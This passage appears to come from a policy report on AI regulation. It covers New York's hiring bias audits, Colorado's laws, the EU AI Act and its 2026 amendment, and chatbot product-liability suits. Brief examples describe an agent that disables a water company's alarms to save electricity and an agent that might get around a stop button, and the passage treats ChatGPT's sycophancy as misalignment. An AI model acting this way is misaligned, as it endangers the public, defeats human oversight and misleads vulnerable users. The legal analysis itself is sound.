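Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the definition. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer has no such software, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such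 as warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell short of four-fifths, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.67 could help someone sue them under federal law, which may cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers did this, but their numbers are what one would expect if they had. If so, the old federal four-fifths threshold affects which audits the public sees, even though the city never adopted it.

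City officials did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review calling the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the 32 posted bias audits it checked, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

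### What the ratio leaves unmeasured

Local Law 144 adopted the calculation from the 1978 guidelines but not the step that should follow it, checking whether the test is related to the job. Software that picked applicants at random would therefore do very well in an audit, because its ratio would be close to 1.

In 2023, the EEOC settled its first AI hiring case. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit of the same system would not have had to compare age groups.

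Bias against disabled applicants is harder to express as a ratio. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and a blind applicant and an autistic applicant may face different obstacles in the same video interview, so a single figure for both could hide either problem. The EEOC had addressed disability in separate guidance on hiring software in 2022. Federal anti-discrimination law therefore covered more than its best-known measure, the ratio of hiring rates, and New York narrowed the focus when it built its audits around that ratio.

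Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The omission makes statistical sense, because with five applicants a single hire moves the selection rate by 20 percentage points. But as a result, there may be no ratio for the people employers hire least often.

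Auditors see some of these limits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm built for Local Law 144 audits and list the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself among the difficulties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

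An impact ratio can reveal some kinds of misalignment. If developers want software that finds good engineers and it learns to favor men, the difference should appear in the selection rates. But the ratio detects harm only when it affects the listed groups unequally. An agent that shuts off a hospital's water would have an impact ratio of 1, because it harms men and women alike.

### Research on biased software came first

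Defenders of bias audits can reply that people discovered biased software before they asked for a law. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's, a London medical school, had screened applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after it learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". That year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to about 35% of darker-skinned women but for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

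The reply is right that the four-fifths rule did not create the problem of biased software, and Title VII was a response to an injustice that people could see without calculating a ratio.

The reply is weaker on the choice of measure. By 2020 researchers had several other measures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared a court program's errors by race and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. An employer can't easily do the same, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It can calculate selection rates from just a list of applicants and a record of who got through. This is a good practical reason to use selection rates, and it would have held even without the 1978 guidelines.

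But the law had also influenced the researchers. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst used a legal term in the title of their 2016 article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, and Wright and colleagues observe that many software tools for detecting bias treat the four-fifths ratio as a standard measure, although it is a convention of American employment law. Local Law 144 also created a market for auditors, who now have a financial interest in audits, much like members of an instrument constituency. But that market exists largely because of the law, so it is poor evidence of why the council chose audits.

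### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's first approach covered more kinds of discrimination and did not use a ratio. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds that included age and disability. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination if they developed or used "high-risk" AI, which plays a substantial role in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. Alston & Bird list further duties, including impact assessments, a technique from risk regulation.

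The law never took effect. Critics said it would stifle innovation, and legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). EPIC, an American privacy group, says the new law removes the earlier law's duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes and impact assessments.

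From 1 January 2027, businesses in Colorado must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the outcome is bad for the person, the business has 30 days to describe the software's role, and it must let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The law applies only to technology that processes personal data. In effect, Colorado has replaced a duty drawn from discrimination law with rights that closely resemble those in data protection law. Discrimination claims continue under older statutes, with fault divided between the software's developer and the business that used it. A woman of 60 who suspects that software rejects older applicants can check her own data, but the new law doesn't give her figures about other applicants.

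Biased software was no less dangerous in 2026 than in 2024, and discrimination law was just as available. But the strength of the opposition had changed, which suggests that politics mattered more here than the supply of tools. Opinion did not divide neatly, though. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union testified for the replacement, according to a hearing record of the Colorado General Assembly (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that xAI's case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended.

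Illinois applies discrimination law to AI without using a ratio of hiring rates. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### The four-fifths rule loses federal support

The federal government is abandoning the 1978 guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII. NT Lakis reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Ogletree Deakins notes that the EEOC's agenda projected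 a final rule in November 2026.

Former EEOC leaders object that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on deliberate discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, according to Husch Blackwell's summary of their response. Local Law 144 has its own formula, so New York's auditors can keep calculating impact ratios whatever happens to the guidelines. But employers will have less reason to worry about a low ratio if federal agencies stop asking about it.

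## Product safety law: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its drafters took much of their method from the law on goods. From December 2027, a company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to check it for bias before it goes on sale, much as a toy maker has to check that a trampoline is safe. This duty falls mainly on the company that develops the software, whereas in New York the employers who use such software are responsible for audits.

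### How a trampoline gets its CE mark

The method dates from 1985, when each country had its own safety rules for goods. A machine that was legal in Belgium might be illegal in Italy, and European governments were slow to agree on common specifications for each product. Under that year's "New Approach", now called the New Legislative Framework, legislators agree only on general safety goals and leave the details to others. The aim was to help goods cross borders as much as to keep people safe.

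*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains how EU product safety law works. Legislators write "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not endanger children who play with it in a foreseeable way. Private standardisation organisations then write technical standards that spell out what this means for each kind of toy. Separate standards cover trampolines, chemistry sets and "olfactory board games". If a manufacturer follows the standard, authorities assume that the toy meets the legal requirements, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Manufacturers may interpret the requirements themselves, but following the standard is cheaper and legally safer.

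The check is called a conformity assessment. For many products the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone, but for others it has to hire a "notified body", usually a private certification firm such as one of the German TÜV companies. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. Public officials mostly get involved later, when market surveillance authorities inspect goods on sale and order dangerous ones off the market. By contrast, a public agency has to approve each medicine before anyone can sell it.

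### From ethics to conformity assessment

EU politicians discussed AI as an ethical problem before they treated it as a product safety problem. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, promised a law on AI's "human and ethical implications". An expert group advising the Commission had discussed "red lines", uses of AI that the law should never permit, but members reported that the group dropped the term under industry pressure. A moratorium on facial recognition appeared in a leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 policy paper but not in the published version.

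The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI by risk. It banned four practices: two forms of manipulation, "social scoring" by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. It required disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, and only encouraged voluntary codes for most other AI. The main part of the proposal was a set of duties for "high-risk" systems, for which the Commission used product law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the wording to a 2008 EU Decision containing model clauses for product legislation.

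The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The Commission can add uses within these areas, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

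The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, check the training data, document how the system works, make it accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Machines such as saws have long had emergency stops, but an AI agent, unlike a saw, might find a way around one.

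The proposal took clauses from product safety law, and with them its reliance on private organisations to write the standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, arguably the most important actors in the proposal, although its text mentions neither. Both have a background in engineering but none in fundamental rights. They might have to decide, for instance, how much more often hiring software may wrongly reject women than men. A company could then follow the standard, check its own compliance and apply the CE mark.

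Of the systems in the eight areas, only those for biometric identification needed assessment by a notified body, and even they could do without it once standards existed. This makes it less likely that an instrument constituency was behind the proposal. A network devoted to conformity assessment would presumably have given more work to the certification firms that earn their income from it.

The proposal gave almost no role to the people AI systems affect. Product law deals with makers and sellers, and a rejected job applicant is not a maker, a seller or even a customer. Unlike the GDPR, the proposal gave people no right to complain to a regulator. The Commission estimated that enforcing the law would take between 1 and 25 extra staff in each member state. The EU's data protection authorities called the absence of affected individuals from the proposal a "blind spot". The final Act added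 a right to complain and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation.

Officials first worried about the "ethical implications" of AI and later restated that worry in terms that an existing tool, conformity assessment, could handle. This supports the view that available solutions shaped which dangers were defined as problems. The Act's bans are evidence against that view, because they came out of the argument about rights and the 2008 model clauses contain nothing like them.

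### Why the method needs an intended purpose

To test whether a trampoline is safe, you need to know that it is for jumping on and roughly how heavy the children will be. The AI Act therefore relies on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk and how accurate it has to be. The proposal said that training data should be "free of errors and complete", but only to the extent that the intended purpose required. Photographs of adults might be good enough to train a system that opens office doors, but useless for one that recognises pupils at a school.

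A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius showed how badly such models fitted the proposal using GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that continued whatever text a user gave it. The proposal made the providers of chatbots responsible for telling people that they were dealing with a machine. But OpenAI sold access to a model, not a finished chatbot. If somebody used GPT-3 to write Twitter posts, it was unclear who the provider was, and the two scholars asked whether GPT-3 was supposed to end every text with "#bot".

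A vendor could also avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling a general system that its customers could set up to manipulate people. A small company that adapted a general-purpose model for hiring would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to assess the system's conformity, even if it didn't understand the model well enough to do so, because the model's developer had no high-risk purpose.

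Misalignment causes a deeper difficulty, because a provider's stated intention is a poor guide to how dangerous a misaligned system is. The Act covers AI in critical infrastructure, such as water supply, only if it is a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. The preamble excludes systems that only optimise performance, which might apply to the earlier example of an agent that runs a water company's pumps and disables the alarms to save electricity. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, so a lawyer could argue that the agent is covered.

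The Act requires testing, logs and monitoring after sale for high-risk systems, and any of these could reveal a misaligned system, whatever its provider intended. The preamble to the 2026 amendment also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

### The late rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states began discussing this gap in late 2021. In December 2022 the Council, which represents their governments, adopted a position that would require general-purpose systems to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but governments had been negotiating the text for months, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it.

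ChatGPT changed the debate in the European Parliament. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Negotiators reached a compromise in December.

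The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

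The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Financial regulators already used the term for the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, and since 2022 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to assess their "systemic risks". Legislators took the term and the duty to assess such risks from platform law to help fill a gap left by product law.

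The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023, about five weeks before negotiators reached a compromise on the Act. A preamble creates no duties, but it helps to interpret those in the articles. A later code of practice covers loss of control in much more detail.

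Misalignment therefore entered the Act more than two years after the proposal, in language taken from diplomacy rather than product safety law. Legislators created a new category because the existing method could not handle general-purpose models. This counts against a strong solution-first account. A weaker version still holds, because the duties in the new category, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, are familiar from other laws.

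### Kaminski on "policy baggage"

Most critics of the proposal asked whether its parts would work, but Kaminski's 2023 law review article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, asks what officials commit themselves to when they describe AI's harms as risks. Unlike a harm, which has already happened to somebody, a risk lies in the future, usually concerns a population, and is something people accept for the sake of a benefit. Kaminski argues that officials who choose this description also take on "policy baggage": the tools, habits and known problems that risk regulation brings from fields such as chemicals and nuclear power.

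Under risk regulation, regulators tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, without asking whether they should use it at all. They also tend to prefer what experts can quantify. Kaminski cites America's nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Risk regulation can also hide political choices inside technical figures. When American regulators used animal studies to set safe levels of chemicals in food for people, they applied a factor of one hundred, which was based more on intuition than on science. A European standard that set an acceptable error rate for hiring software would involve a similar choice. Risk regulation by itself usually doesn't compensate the people it fails to protect, leaving that to liability law.

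Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation, which leave out different things.

- American agencies developed quantitative risk assessment between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials multiply the probability of a harm by its size and compare the result with the benefits. Whatever nobody can measure tends to drop out.
- Democratic oversight follows the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which the public can read a study of a project's effects before work begins. The study happens once, and the law sets no limit on the harm it may reveal.
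- Under a British model from 2005, regulators rate firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and concentrate their inspections on the riskiest. Kaminski regards the AI Act as a clear descendant. Its sharp tiers mean that a system just below the high-risk line may face almost no rules.
- In enterprise risk management, a company keeps watch over its own risks, as in the voluntary AI framework of the US standards agency NIST. This can continue throughout a system's life, but outsiders rarely see the results.

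The differences explain some arguments in which both sides seem to want the same thing. Campaigners who ask for an "impact assessment" may expect a public document that people can use to oppose a project, while a company may mean an internal file.

The article is also relevant to loss of control. Kaminski points out that complex systems are prone to rare and very large failures that nobody can predict precisely. Kaminski also says that AI laws and proposals make too little use of kill switches, emergency training and thresholds for shutting a system down. The AI Act's stop button is only a partial remedy. Legislators could have borrowed these techniques from other industries, so a shortage of tools doesn't explain why they used them so little.

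Kaminski accepts that risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI and doesn't want to abandon it. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short summary for Lawfare, Kaminski asks regulators to add other tools to it. The argument is stronger on the consequences of choosing risk regulation than on why officials chose it.

### The single market as another explanation

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general authority over the ethics or safety of AI. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to harmonise national laws so that the single market works better, and the Commission based nearly all of its proposal on that article. The main exception was the ban on live biometric identification by police, which relied on the EU's power over data protection. On this view, the Commission chose product law because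 a law about selling things across borders was likely to survive a challenge in court, not because anyone there was looking for a new use for product law.

The proposed Act aimed to stop member states from making their own AI rules, because different rules would divide the market. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that this restriction covered all AI systems, although most of the Act's duties applied only to high-risk ones. National parliaments therefore could not necessarily deal with dangers that the Act left out. For example, EU law might prevent a country from limiting the carbon footprint of AI systems.

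Article 114 helps explain why the AI Act took the form of product safety law, but it doesn't require CE marks. The Digital Services Act rests on the same article and regulates platforms without treating them as products. Product safety law also had model clauses from 2008 that were ready to copy, and manufacturers were already putting AI into lifts, machines and medical devices that needed a CE mark. A different method would have given those manufacturers two systems to follow.

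Congress does not depend on a European single market for its powers, yet Kaminski found that proposals in Congress and in Washington state also relied on assessing and reducing risks. Treaty law can explain why the European version looks like product regulation, but not why lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic defined AI's harms as risks. Kaminski mentions a simpler reason, which is that AI systems are opaque and their harms are hard to trace to one cause. This makes it difficult for victims to sue afterwards and attractive for governments to act beforehand.

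Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the Act's definition of AI mainly establishes what the EU may regulate and does too little to identify what can go wrong. They want regulators to examine three lasting components of any AI product: its decision model, its data and its interface. They are right about the definition, but the Act also defines the problem through its lists of banned and high-risk uses, which describe in some detail who might be harmed and how. Tomić and Štimac attribute the definition's vagueness to policymakers' limited understanding of the technology and the EU's need for consensus among its members, two causes unrelated to which policy tools were available.

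### The 2026 amendment

In 2021 the Commission expected the technical standards for high-risk AI to appear in 2024 or 2025. They were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the system. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment that postponed them began in a package the Commission published on 19 November 2025 and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Duties for the eight areas now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this delay for a broad pause in regulation.

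The borrowed method partly caused the delay. Essential requirements are often too general for a company to apply without standards, so the Act depended on private committees finishing those standards. A public regulator might have been just as slow to write them.

The amendment also takes machinery, a classic subject of EU product law, largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machines by August 2028. The amendment moves supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, if the same company or group developed both the system and the model.

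Legislators used the same amendment to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. The Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. Some weeks after it was published, around New Year 2026, users of X had its chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real women and children, which caused outrage in many countries. Parliament insisted on a ban, and its negotiator Michael McNamara called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

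The garbage can model fits this episode fairly well. Legislators had reopened the Act mainly to change deadlines and reduce paperwork, and people who wanted a ban took the opportunity. The Act already had a list of prohibited practices, so the drafters could add two points to it instead of writing a separate law. But the list did not create the problem, since the harm was plain to see and criminal law already covered some of it. The AI Act had the advantage of applying to companies that put such systems on the market as well as to the people who used them.

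To make the ban work, legislators had to change their policy tool to fit the harm by going beyond a system's intended purpose. A general image generator is not meant for undressing people, even if it does so on request. The European Union's amendment therefore covers providers who intend their system to make such images, and also providers for whose systems the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and who have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them, such as filters or training the model to refuse.

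A test based on foreseeable outcomes could apply to some misaligned behaviour too, since it doesn't depend on what the provider wanted. Yet none of the amendment's 47 recitals mentions alignment or loss of control. Nudification had victims whom people could recognise and who could describe what had happened to them, but when Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, nobody could point to comparable victims of a loss of control.

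## Product liability: chatbots as defective products

Product safety law tries to keep dangerous goods off the market. Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer after its goods have hurt them, so a case can't begin without a victim.

Modern American product liability law dates from the 1960s. William Greenman was turning a piece of wood on a home power tool when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. In 1963 California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to compensate him whether or not it had been careless. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries from defective goods because injured people could do little to protect themselves. Most other states adopted similar rules.

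### What a claimant has to show

The claimant must show that the thing is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused her injury. Suppose a kettle's handle snaps and the water scalds her. If she sues for negligence, she has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test that its competitors carry out. Under strict liability she only has to show that the handle was defective, and the manufacturer is liable even if it tested every kettle it sold.

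A kettle has a manufacturing defect if its handle is cracked, and a design defect if the handles on all kettles of that model are too weak. A company can also be liable for failing to warn, for example if the handle gets dangerously hot and the instructions don't include a warning. In design cases, strict liability is closer to negligence because many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That is fairly close to asking whether a careful manufacturer would have done better.

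### A theory from social media cases

In 2021 Matthew Bergman, who had represented asbestos victims for more than two decades, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center. Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. Lawyers therefore sued social media companies over features the companies had designed themselves, such as endless feeds and weak age checks, and called these features product defects. In 2023 a federal court in California let much of this litigation go ahead.

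Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project then filed the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company in October 2024. In a later motion in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they describe themselves as seeking to "apply traditional product liability concepts to hold tech companies legally accountable". The defence lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) observe in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts are again encountering the social media vocabulary of "product", "defect" and "design choices" in AI cases.

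This is close to an admission that the lawyers had a legal theory and were looking for uses for it. Bergman has applied product liability to asbestos, social media and chatbots, much as an instrument constituency applies one policy tool to successive problems. The part of the theory meant to avoid Section 230 may be unnecessary for chatbots, because the law protects websites from liability for other people's words, and it is doubtful that it protects a company whose own model writes the text. The lawyers influenced how the harm was described, but they didn't invent it. They couldn't sue without clients, and the families had lost children before anyone drafted a complaint about defective design.

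### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users chat with invented characters and imitations of celebrities, and app stores then rated it suitable for children 12 and over. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and had sexual conversations with some of the characters. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a character from *Game of Thrones*.

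Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. Her complaint concerned both what the characters had written and how the company had designed the app. The defendants mainly argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case and that the app was a service, not a product.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Courts had long refused to treat words and ideas as products, even when parents blamed a violent video game for a killing. But in 2022 a Florida court had accepted that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit claiming that it had distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff. The *Garcia* court combined the two positions, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the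 app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The claims about design could therefore continue under product liability. Garcia alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and didn't let them exclude indecent content. The characters also imitated people, by stuttering or appearing to type, for example, and many insisted that they were real. Six weeks earlier, the Garante had fined the company behind Replika partly over its age checks. The Italian regulator and the American court had unrelated legal reasons to examine more than what chatbots wrote to children, and both considered whether the companies had checked users' ages.

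It may not be possible to separate the app from its words. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but the same could be said of nearly anything a chatbot writes, since the company's design produces all of its text. The judge was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free speech organisation FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that this followed only a cursory analysis. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's could give false hope about how such cases will end.

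No court resolved these disputes, because Character.AI settled Garcia's case and four others in early 2026. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent, reports that the company had by then stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and added pop-ups about mental health services. The lawsuits seem to have changed the product faster than any ruling could have.

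### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that it could not generate enough cash because of high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had $50 million to $100 million in assets, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

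Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that an investment vehicle had bid just over $32 million for its chatbot platform in an auction that ended in early December. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims belonging to the company. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

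The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the bankruptcy court agrees, the buyer can run the same chatbot without owing anything to people it hurt under the previous owner. Those people would have to seek a share of the sale money alongside other creditors. They may still be able to recover from Google, because the Florida court also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker.

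Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale for a different reason: it would transfer children's private chats to a new owner. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claim that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors. The dispute had started over a defective product and was now partly about personal data.

### Raine v. OpenAI

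Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

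Raine's parents claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. The lawyers' November 2025 motion lists the defects that their case shares with seven others against OpenAI. ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, encouraged users to keep talking and was available at all hours. It was also sycophantic, meaning it tended to mirror and affirm whatever the user felt.

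Sycophancy is arguably a form of misalignment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it considered too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval in training. The shop's complaints agent failed for much the same reason. Under strict liability the families don't have to show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be sycophantic, only that its sycophancy was a defect and that the defect caused harm. When somebody has been hurt, product liability can therefore deal with misaligned behaviour more directly than the data protection and anti-discrimination laws that governments have used on AI.

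The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve of them, including Raine's. OpenAI supported the coordination and Raine's parents opposed it. The court also suspended the cases until a new judge took over. In August that judge approved lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI.

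Two other cases test how far OpenAI is liable for harm to people other than the user. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). American courts have long allowed bystanders to claim for defective products, so it may not matter whether the victim used ChatGPT. OpenAI is also asking a court to dismiss a claim about a shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. If courts widely accept such arguments, product liability will cover little of the harm from misuse.

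### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether an AI system is a product. On 16 September 2025 Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing about chatbots. In written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". About two weeks later Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act.

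The bill, which remains a proposal, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. It would cover mental distress as well as physical injury. The federal government and state attorneys general could also sue, and a developer couldn't use its terms of service to escape liability. A company that uses someone else's AI system could be liable too, for example if it had substantially modified the system.

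Durbin and Hawley chose product liability, the legal theory that the witnesses' lawyers were already using. The lawyers had found that it could survive a motion to dismiss before legislators wrote it into a bill, which supports a limited solution-first reading. But the deaths put chatbots on the senators' agenda, and there is no sign that the availability of product liability did so.

### The European Union's two directives

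The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Lawyers disagreed about whether the original directive covered software, which it didn't mention. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

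A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it may be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which would cover many cases of misalignment.

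Liability covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Information as such is not a product. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that bad advice from its model is more like the newspaper column than a faulty appliance. The dispute in Garcia over software and its words may therefore recur in Europe.

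In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bringing fault-based claims under national law. If a company breached certain duties of care, such as those in the AI Act, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. This could have helped a job applicant rejected by biased software, a harm that product liability does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

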